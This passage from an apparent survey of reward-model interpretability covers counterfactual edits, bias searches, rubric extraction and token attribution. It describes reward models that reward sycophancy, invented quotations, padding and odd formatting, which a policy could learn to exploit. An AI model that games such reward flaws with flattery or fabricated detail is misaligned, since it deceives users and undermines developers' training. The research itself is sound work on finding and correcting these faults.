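Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) study why a reward model scored one particular response above another, which an average effect doesn't explain. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, they look for edits that would reverse the order. They start with two responses to one prompt and a list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and edits around them, making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. The reward model then compares each edited response with the other, unedited response.

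Jiang and colleagues call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the order and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the order.

In one example, two versions of a small reward model both scored a response that withheld private information about a phone number higher than one that tried to identify its owner. The versions had the same architecture but different training data. For the older version, making the higher-scoring response less appropriate, relevant, assertive, informative or sensitive was enough to reverse the order. For the newer version, only the edits to informativeness and sensitivity did so. Both versions would count as correct on a benchmark, although the newer one depended less on the manner of the response and more on how it handled private information. The method also exposed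 a fault in the newer version, which gave a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights a higher reward after GPT-4o edited the refusal to be disrespectful to the user.

A flip rate depends on how close the original comparison was. An edit worth 0.3 points reverses a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 2, so flip rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable. On short responses from a helpfulness dataset, the method found at least one reversing edit for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons. On HelpSteer2, it did so in 33%. Responses in HelpSteer2 are much longer, and Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear winner. The method also compares a rewritten response with one that the rewriter hasn't touched, so corrected typos or general polish could cause some of the reversals.

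### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to compare the preferences of reward models with those of people. They studied five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

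GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrote it again to reduce the attribute. The two rewrites formed the pair, so the contrast depended on the rewriting instructions. For jargon, the second rewrite had to use simple language for non-experts, so the pairs compare technical language with deliberately plain language rather than with an ordinary answer.

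Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. For each pair, three people voted for the better version or declared a tie. Paid participants did this for four of the attributes, and the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs, which required specialist knowledge.

On average, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, more than twice the human rate of 20.9%. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. People chose the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and the LLM judges in about 75–85%.

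A model and people can have similar totals but disagree about individual pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice differed from the human majority. It differed in 12.6% of pairs for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than choosing at random.

Across all five attributes, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This figure appears to cover only the reward models, since the attempt to repair them starts from the same number. Each evaluation is one model's choice on one pair in which GPT-4o had deliberately exaggerated an attribute, so 39.4% is not the share of ordinary comparisons that reward models get wrong. The figure also includes cases where people chose the exaggerated version and the model didn't.

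Some of these conflicts reflect noisy votes. The published agreement rates count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The rate for length is 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority were unanimous, compared with about 57% for vagueness. People's overall preference for the shorter version may be real, but the majority on any one length pair could easily have gone the other way with different voters.

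The training data may partly explain the models' preferences. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference pairs, Skywork, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary responses may accompany expertise or correct detail, so annotators could have chosen the responses for those qualities instead. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of an attribute and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. These correlations are consistent with reward models exaggerating weak patterns in their training data, but they don't prove that those patterns caused the models' preferences.

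Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them on additional, deliberately edited pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They selected training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preference label unchanged. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute, sometimes with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

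After this training, the average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Conflict fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and the confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. It also fell by 3 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These last three changes could be due to chance.

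The augmentation method may explain these increases. Kumar and colleagues assigned prefixes at random, which teaches a reward model to ignore them. Bharadwaj and colleagues always put the attribute in the losing response, which teaches the model to penalise it. This penalty helps when a model favours an attribute more than people do, but these reward models already chose structured and sycophantic versions no more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's writing is unknown.

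### When a preference is an error

The preference that bias strength measures may be one the developer wants. A correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, and a numbered list may be the best format for a recipe. Researchers need a standard to compare a preference with before they can call it unintended.

Human votes are the most direct standard if the aim is to please the people who vote. But the result depends on who votes, as the contrast between ordinary users and policy experts at OpenAI showed. A majority vote among three people can also hide a close disagreement. Voters can also share the fault being measured. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model could agree with their votes and still favour flattery that its developer doesn't want.

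An LLM judge is cheaper than human raters and can label thousands of pairs. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if the reward model favours it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses it in fewer than half of the pairs. This test can find disagreements between the two models, but it misses any preference they share. The LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so a test using them could have counted a reward model's preference for flattery as correct.

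A written specification doesn't depend on anyone's taste in individual answers. Fein and colleagues, for example, specify that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. A reward model that breaks this order errs by that standard. But the test requires questions with known answers, and it can't determine how much warmth or detail a response should have. Someone also has to decide whether the rule suits the question, because a hedged answer may be better than a direct one on a medical question where the evidence is divided.

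## Finding preferences that nobody has named

Counterfactual pairs measure how much a reward model favours an attribute, but a researcher has to choose the attribute first. Nobody at OpenAI was likely to test for goblins before they appeared in the models' answers. Two kinds of method use language models to suggest what to look for. The first searches for single attributes and tests each one on edited responses. The second describes the whole reward model in a page or two of criteria, then checks how often a judge following those criteria agrees with the reward model.

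### A search with two objectives

Wang and colleagues search for attributes that a reward model favours and a more capable judge doesn't. They measure each candidate attribute's bias strength and the share of the counterfactual pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the attribute. They look for attributes with a high bias strength and a low share of judge choices. A search based on bias strength alone would mostly return correctness, relevance and other qualities that a reward model should favour.

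The researchers wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, the meaning of dreams and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and a language model turned each description into many user prompts. The search then runs separately on each topic:

1. Six open language models, from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen with 72 billion, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
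2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that are more common among the low-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores beforehand, so these are really the answers with the highest rewards. A model that has to explain low scores tends to name flaws, which is what the search needs. Clustering merges near-duplicates and leaves 64 candidates.
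3. A rewriter adds each candidate to existing answers, and the reward model scores them again. The search discards up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest bias strengths. Claude then compares the pairs for the remaining candidates, and the search discards up to 30% of these, starting with the ones Claude likes most. Claude comes second because its calls are the largest cost.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate has both a higher bias strength and a lower win rate with the judge.
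5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, using the survivor's history and the rest of the population. The 64 variations and their 16 parents return to step 3 with a fresh sample of prompts. After five rounds, ten candidates remain.

In the final test, three language models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each rewrite the answers, because any one of them might change something else along with the attribute. An effect counts only if it appears with at least two of the rewriters. To check this, the researchers double the second-smallest of the three p-values to get a combined p-value, then multiply that by 17, the number of attributes in their final table. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 give 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, which passes the threshold of 0.01 even though the effect is not significant with one rewriter.

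### Triple spaces and invented quotations

Fein and colleagues mainly tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. For 10 of the candidates, both the reward model's preference and Claude's opposing preference were statistically significant.

Some of the 17 are stock phrases, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" or opening by claiming to give objective analysis without political bias. Others concern substance, such as quoting a named official without a source. In one pair, the original answer declined to comment on whether a newspaper had printed a correction. The rewritten answer declined in the same words, then quoted an invented editor-in-chief as saying "That's false." Another candidate appeared on requests for help with dishonest behaviour, where the answer still refuses but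 then lists the mistakes that usually get people caught.

Invented detail had one of the clearest effects. It raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude chose the version with the invented detail in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 points predicts that annotators would choose that version about 93% of the time. In their case study of this bias, Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to change whether an answer refused or complied, because adding detail could have turned a refusal into an answer, which might itself have raised the reward.

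The strangest result came from questions about politicians, where the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. None of the sampled answers had this spacing, so the language model in step 2 couldn't have found it by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The search found it by mutating earlier candidates. A flaw like this is easy to recognise, but people are unlikely to think of testing for it. It is also unlikely to matter in training unless the policy sometimes writes that way.

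To save money, the researchers made these measurements using the original answer as the version without the attribute. This works only if the original seldom has the attribute. Triple spaces never appeared in the originals, but 33% of the original answers about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. In a third of the pairs for that attribute, both answers had it, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

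The other weakness is that each pair compares a rewritten answer with an untouched one, which RATE corrects with a second rewrite. The rewriters were told to leave mistakes alone, and GPT-5 mini, itself one of the three rewriters, rated most of the edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. But the reward differences from different rewriters correlated only moderately across individual answers, at about 0.51 to 0.53, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single pair. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a rewrite changes only the attribute.

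A low win rate with Claude also doesn't prove that a preference is a fault. Inventing a quotation is wrong by almost any standard, but the 17 candidates also include suggesting a mental health professional if a topic causes distress, and adding a short checklist for reporting misconduct to a platform or the police. A developer might want either of these on some prompts, so someone still has to read the pairs.

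### What the search can miss

To estimate recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, researchers need to know which biases exist. Wang and colleagues therefore created biases using three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. The same model served as both reward model and judge. Whenever the attribute was present, the researchers added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted it from the judge's score. They then added random noise to both scores.

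The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the attribute was in the samples mattered more. Detection was best when many of the answers had the attribute and many didn't. To illustrate why, suppose the language model reads eight answers to a prompt. If half of all answers have the attribute, there is a 99% chance that the eight include at least one answer with it and one without it. The chance falls to 83% if 20% of all answers have the attribute, and to 8% if only 1% do.

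The test covers only the proposal step, with ten trials for each setting, and any language model can name all three attributes. It supports the researchers' claim that they probably missed no obvious and widespread bias, but it provides little evidence about rare or subtle ones.

Mutation is supposed to reach attributes that are absent from the samples, as it did with triple spaces. To see whether it helps in general, the researchers compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic: five rounds with four variations of each survivor, three rounds with eight variations, and a single round that ranked all 320 at once (a best-of-N search). The five-round search found the best set of biases, followed by the three-round search, then the single round. But the researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any attribute that passed the final test. They describe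 the trends as roughly consistent across topics and say that firm conclusions would need more runs. Part of the advantage may come from retesting. In the five-round search, a candidate that does well by luck on one batch of prompts has to do well on new batches to survive, while the single-round search doesn't check it again before the final test.

The choice of samples also limits the search. The answers came from six models other than the policy in training, and their answers to synthetic prompts may differ considerably from that policy's rollouts. For instance, if only the policy in training compares bugs to goblins, the proposal step gets no samples with that comparison, and the search can reach it only by mutation. Sampling from that policy would make the search more relevant to training.

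Some preferences don't fit the method. The rewriting instructions normally hold length and tone constant, so testing a general preference for longer answers would conflict with them. Fein and colleagues studied the same Skywork model along with four others and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in the group. They also found a preference related to the order of answers. Reward models also respond to the writing style of particular language models. Such a style consists of many small habits, so it is hard to describe in one sentence and harder to add with a minimal edit.

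The search also discards any flaw that the judge favors. With the LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, it would discard flattery. Wang and colleagues point out that their method works for any two models, even if neither is better. A developer can therefore repeat the search with a second judge from another company, although this still misses any preference that both judges share with the reward model.

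### Training a model to explain scores

The evolutionary search has to start again for each topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model, the explainer, to compare two responses and state why a particular reward model scored one higher. The explainer writes short phrases such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The researchers call these mechanisms, although the phrases describe the text of a response, not anything inside the reward model.

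Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 scored pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Explanations learned this way may be plausible without being true, so the second stage tests new ones. The explainer generates several candidates for each of 4,000 new pairs. For each candidate, GPT-5.4 mini adds the attribute to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the reward. The researchers then use DPO to make explanations that pass both tests more probable and those that fail either less probable.

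In one test pair, both answers respond to the question "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer rambled about herbivores and included a confused remark about wings. When the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start and changed nothing else, the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

Requiring both tests gives some protection against mistaking the editor's incidental changes for the effect of the attribute. Suppose the attribute's true effect on the reward is d, the effect of the incidental changes is t, and both are the same for the two edits. Adding the attribute then changes the reward by d + t, and removing it changes the reward by −d + t. The first is positive and the second negative only if d is larger than the absolute value of t. If the editor's polish alone raises the reward by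 0.5 points, an attribute that raises it by 0.3 points passes the first test and fails the second.

On 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair, 38–48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model used as explainer. The pass rate was 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19–23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The second stage therefore helped, but most of the trained explainers' explanations still failed at least one test.

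The test is also lenient, because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, an explanation would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Jiang and colleagues' method scored below a quarter, so that figure can't be an exact baseline. A comparison with randomly chosen explanations would help interpret the results.

He and colleagues also gave a judge the explanation and the two responses, and asked which response the explanation fit better. The judge picked the one with the higher reward 82–92% of the time. With one combination of explainer and reward model, the judge picked the higher-reward response in 92% of cases, but the explanations passed both editing tests in only 48%. An explanation can describe a real difference between two responses that didn't cause the gap in reward. For example, if the higher-reward response is correct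 and is the only one with headings, the judge can identify it from the explanation "uses headings" even if the reward model ignores headings.

### Six suspicious preferences and a repair

To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged the survivors into six attributes:

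- padding that repeats the same content in more words
- polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics that the user didn't ask about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and a rewriter can add any of them to a response. But the evidence for each is a few edits to a few pairs, not an average over hundreds of prompts, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as measurements. The list also includes both assertive wording, which makes an answer sound more certain, and a stated margin of error, which makes it sound less certain. The reward model may well favour both, on different prompts, but the list doesn't show which prompts favour which.

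The same problem is more visible in a longer list of 15 general preferences, which the researchers compiled from 100 pairs. The reward model supposedly favours answers that minimise unnecessary commentary, but also answers that give background beyond the question and sometimes extra explanation that adds little information. Such a list can explain almost any choice between a short and a long answer after the fact.

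The researchers next tried to remove the suspicious preferences. In preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, they used GPT-4o to insert one of the attributes into the rejected response. They kept only pairs in which the chosen response was still better and lacked the attribute. They then trained the reward model on an equal mix of these and ordinary pairs. To show how much of the improvement comes from extra data alone, they also trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table gives scores, in percent, on two tests of how well a reward model resists superficial tricks.

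| Reward model and test | Before | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

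Targeted data beat ordinary data every time, but ordinary data also produced most of the improvement on RewardHackBench. RM-Mistral-7B gained 6.0 points with ordinary data and 8.5 with targeted data. For the Skywork model, the targeted data added almost nothing. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

The gains don't match the six attributes very well. Several of the attributes concern style, but on the style questions in RewardHackBench, the RM-Mistral model with targeted data did slightly worse than the one with ordinary data. It did better on broken reasoning, flattery and off-topic answers. The targeted pairs may have taught it more generally to give less weight to presentation. That would be useful, but it wouldn't confirm that the explainer had named the right faults.

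### Writing the reward model out as a rubric

A list of biases leaves out everything the reward model does well, and how it trades one quality against another. Sodhi and colleagues tried to capture all of this at OpenAI with Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). The method looks for a rubric that makes an LLM judge reproduce the reward model's preferences. For each pair of responses, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and so does the judge when it follows the rubric. ARGO minimises the average KL divergence between the two:

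minimise over rubrics: E[KL(P_reward model(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂, given the rubric))].

For a single pair, the divergence is p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the reward model's probability that the first response is better and q is the judge's. If the reward model gives 82%, the loss is zero when the judge also gives 82%, 0.22 when the judge gives 50%, and 0.97 when the judge gives 18%. If the reward model gives 55% and the judge 45%, the loss is only 0.02, although they prefer different responses. The objective therefore depends mostly on pairs where the reward model has a clear preference.

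A rubric is a piece of text, so ARGO can't adjust it by small numerical steps. Instead, it uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write rubrics. In each round, this writer generates a set of candidate rubrics. The judge applies each one to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge agrees with the reward model. An update then makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics. ARGO then revises the writer's prompt to include the results of earlier attempts and starts the next round.

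The rubrics changed over a thousand steps of training. Those for the reward model based on policy experts began with elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score for any response with an invented citation. From about step 200, they used percentage weights, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy in one example. After step 600, most of the caps and weights disappeared, and the judge had to combine the criteria itself. Accuracy on new pairs rose at both transitions. But the later rubrics show less precisely how much accuracy counts relative to tone, because part of the reward model's behaviour now depends on the judge's discretion.

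The final rubrics for the two groups of annotators overlap in their broad headings but differ in the details. The ordinary users' rubric puts relevance first and describes concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It rewards warmth and agreement with the user's sentiment, and penalizes excessive caution and refusal to guess. The experts' rubric rewards refusals of under 60 words, and a single targeted question when the user has left something out. It penalizes claims to have done something impossible, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training against the ordinary users' reward model could produce a chatbot that confidently supplies whatever the user requested, with errors that users notice only on closer reading.

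For the reward model that compares web pages, ARGO produced a rubric with most of the weight on content, layout and typography, and less on usability and reliability. This is consistent with the reward model scoring the page with broken buttons above its rival. It also suggests a remedy: adding a second reward signal that tests whether the page functions.

The best rubrics reached an accuracy of about 76% on new pairs from the ordinary users' dataset when ARGO trained them on the reward model's scores, and about 64% when it trained them on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model averages out noise in individual choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. That is plausible, but elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If the same definition applies here, the rubrics trained on the reward model's scores had an advantage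 because they were tested against the same model.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so 76% is less impressive than it may seem. A judge who knew the reward model's choice on 52% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest would also score 76%. The remaining 24% could include many pairs that the reward model scored nearly equally, where a disagreement matters little for the description. But small preferences can decide which responses training reinforces, so a rubric can capture the reward model's main priorities and still omit a habit that training would amplify.

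### Principles from the preference data

ARGO needs a trained reward model, whereas *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) extracts principles directly from the preference pairs. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model uses it to compare responses. The inverse method starts from existing comparisons and tries to find at most n principles that allow a language model to reproduce as many of those comparisons as possible.

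The method requires no training. A language model reads each pair along with the annotator's choice and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar suggestions and draws one at random from each cluster. A language model then applies each principle to all the pairs, marking the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help reproduce the annotators' choices. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

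This makes it easy to check how often each principle applies and how often it matches the annotators. In AlpacaEval, a dataset of human comparisons, a principle favoring numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs and matched the annotators in 73% of those. In PRISM, the same principle applied to 18% of the pairs and matched in 72% of those. A principle favoring overly long responses applied to 97% of the PRISM pairs but matched in only 58% of those. ARGO gives one accuracy for the whole rubric, which doesn't distinguish a weak preference on nearly every pair from a strong one on a few.

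The experiments also show that a high agreement score can reveal very little about the extracted principles. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority about as often without any principles as with the extracted ones, because its own judgments were already close to theirs. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, so that annotators appeared to choose the worse response. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on another 65. The principles must have carried information about the labels, since following them meant going against the model's usual preferences.

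GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A rubric's accuracy therefore depends partly on the judge, since different judges may interpret the same words differently. Claude models used the principles more successfully, though they lost some accuracy, which suggests that the principles' meaning wasn't specific to GPT-4o.

ARGO's 76% accuracy would be easier to interpret if we also knew the accuracy of the same judge with no rubric. If that judge already agreed with the reward model on 70% of pairs, the rubric would account for only 6 percentage points. The steady rise in accuracy during ARGO's training shows that the rubric's wording matters, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be without a rubric.

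### Agreement without the same reasons

A rubric can agree with a reward model's preferences without identifying what the model rewards. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by word count, and in 80% of pairs the longer response also contains more concrete deliverables. A judge who follows the rule "prefer concrete deliverables" would then agree with the reward model 80% of the time. That is higher than ARGO's 76%, even though the reward model doesn't use the rule. A developer who relied on the rule might add deliverables to the training data and find that short answers with good deliverables still score badly.

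Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between their principles and the annotators' choices doesn't prove that anyone applied those principles, and that several different lists may fit the same data equally well. The risk is greater with less data. In one experiment, they extracted three principles for a single user from only nine choices and had no other choices to test them on. They reply that an undesirable principle is a warning even if no annotator consciously followed it. For example, some lists for AlpacaEval included a preference for redundant responses. A reward model trained on that data could learn this preference whatever the annotators had in mind, so the developer has a reason to investigate.

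They also accept that a few sentences can't reproduce every decision, and recommend an ordinary reward model if accuracy matters most. Sodhi and colleagues say that a single rubric is too coarse if the reward model treats sales reports and legal documents differently, and suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt. That would probably raise agreement, but a longer and more conditional rubric is harder to read and has more ways to fit the data for the wrong reasons.

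As a stronger test, Sodhi and colleagues propose removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric, training a policy against the edited judge, and checking whether the behaviour changes. They haven't run this test and say it is unclear how reliably such edits would carry over. The experiment would show what the rubric teaches a policy, but a researcher would have to edit responses to find out whether the reward model's scores depend on the same criteria. For example, according to the ordinary users' rubric, their reward model favours answers that accept the user's premise. A researcher could test this claim on a few hundred counterfactual pairs in which only the treatment of the premise changes, and measure the bias in points of reward, with a margin of error.

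## Attributing a reward to parts of a response

A rubric describes what a reward model favours across many responses, while an attribution method divides the reward for a single response among its tokens or sentences. If an answer scores 3 points, an attribution might assign 2 of them to the opening sentence. This gives researchers a specific passage to examine, but several reasonable ways of dividing a score exist, and they often give different results.

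### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method removes a token and measures how far the reward falls. Deleting the token would shift everything after it, so researchers usually replace it with a null token, one that carries little meaning. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of token i as

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_null).

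Here E is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input, and e_i is the embedding of token i. A positive influence means the token raised the reward. This leave-one-out method scores the original response once and then once more for each token, so a 300-token response takes 301 scorings.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a response that has both a confident opener and a list, and 0 points to any other response. Removing either one from a response that has both loses the point, so leave-one-out assigns 1 point to each, a total of 2 for a response that earned 1. Now suppose either one is enough to earn the point. Removing just one from a response that has both changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns 0 to each, although removing both would lose the point. Real responses can have the same problem if they repeat themselves. If an answer admits uncertainty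 in three places, each admission may look irrelevant because the other two remain.

Replacing a token can also produce text that nobody would write. If the reward falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence around it.

### Estimating the changes from gradients

The gradient of the reward with respect to an embedding measures how quickly the reward changes as that embedding moves in each direction. This gives an estimate of every token's influence at once:

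I_i ≈ ∇R(e_i) · (e_i − e_null).

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many tokens there are. If the null embedding is a vector of zeros, the formula reduces to the gradient times the embedding.

The weakness is that a gradient describes small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. In the toy case, o stands for the opener and l for the list, and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The reward is o · l if the response needs both, and o + l − o · l if either is enough. At o = l = 1, both slopes are 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so the gradient gives the same misleading totals as leave-one-out, 2 and 0. In a real network, the gradient's estimate can also be far from the drop in reward that replacing the word would cause.

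Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline without content to the actual response:

IG_i = (e_i − e_null) · ∫₀¹ ∇R(e_i, at E_null + t(E − E_null)) dt.

E_null is a response made entirely of null tokens. The attributions add up to the difference in reward between the actual response and this baseline. In the toy case, o and l both equal t along the path. The slope for each is t under the first rule and 1 − t under the second. Both slopes average 0.5, so the opener and the list get 0.5 each under either rule.

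In practice, a computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at many points on the path, often several dozen or more, and each point adds computation. Points between the ends are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, so the reward model may behave oddly there. The result also depends on the choice of baseline.

### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts of a response one by one, in random order, and recording how much each part changes the reward when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n parts, this equals

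φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S)],

where S runs over all the sets of parts that don't include i.

If the reward requires both the opener and the list, adding the second one raises the reward by the full point. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. If either is enough, adding the first one raises the reward by the full point, and each again gets 0.5. The values always add up to the difference in reward between the full response and an empty one.

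But this also means that two opposite rules produce identical attributions. A policy that stops writing lists loses all its reward under the first rule and none under the second. A researcher who sees only 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell which rule applies. Scoring the response without its list would show which one does.

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, which means 1,024 scorings for ten sentences and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 tokens. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the parts, but 200 orders of 300 tokens still take about 60,000 scorings. Most subsets are also jumbles of words unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

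### Attention weights and unfinished responses

Two methods need less compute because they use numbers that the reward model can produce in a single pass. The scalar head computes the reward from the activations at the last token, and attention weights determine how much information those activations take from each earlier position. According to *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), Chan and colleagues (2024) use these weights to distribute the reward of a whole response, r(x, y), among its tokens. If a_i is the weight on token i and the weights sum to 1, token i receives a_i · r(x, y).

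A large attention weight suggests that the network used information from that position, but doesn't show whether the information raised or lowered the reward. These weights are never negative, so every token in a response gets credit of the same sign. The activations at a position also contain information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

Multiplying by the total reward creates another problem, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. A token with 10% of the attention would get 0.32 points of a reward of 3.2, but 10.32 points if 100 were added to every reward. Methods that subtract one score from another for the same prompt don't have this problem.

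Prefix differences use such a subtraction. The reward model scores the response up to the end of each sentence, and each sentence gets the change in score since the previous one:

r̂(c_i) = r(x, c₁, …, c_i) − r(x, c₁, …, c_(i−1)).

Suppose the score is 0.2 for the prompt alone, then 1.0, 0.4 and 2.2 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentences get 0.8, −0.6 and 1.8 points, which add up to 2.0, the full score minus the score for the prompt alone. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so one pass can provide all of these scores.

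Developers train reward models on complete responses, so scores for partial responses can be misleading. If a response is cut off after "There are three reasons", its score may fall because it is unfinished. The next sentence then gets credit just for continuing the response.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* avoids this by training a new reward model, whose total is a weighted sum of its sentence differences. The model learns the weights along with the scores. With equal weights, the sum would reduce to an ordinary response-level score. The new model was 2.7% more accurate on RewardBench than a response-level model. This approach is less useful for explaining an existing reward model, because the sentence scores describe the new model's preferences.

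The table shows how four of these methods divide the 1-point reward in the toy case, with the opener before the list. It leaves out attention weights because they depend on the network and not just on its scores.

| Method | Both needed: opener, list | Either enough: opener, list |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
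| Prefix differences | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

### Attributions as training signals

Two recent methods use gradients to give each token its own reward during reinforcement learning. Both were designed to train better policies, so the evidence for them is mostly the policies' test scores.

Wu and colleagues call their method Process-to-Token, or P2T. It works with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. P2T estimates every token's influence on the score of its step, R_s, and gives the token

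R_s + η · w_i · R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|.

The sum runs over the tokens in the step, and η is 0.5 by default. A token with 20% of the total influence gets 1.1 times the step's reward, and a token with 1% gets 1.005 times. Because the formula uses absolute values, a word that lowered the score of a good step gets the same extra credit as a word that raised it by the same amount.

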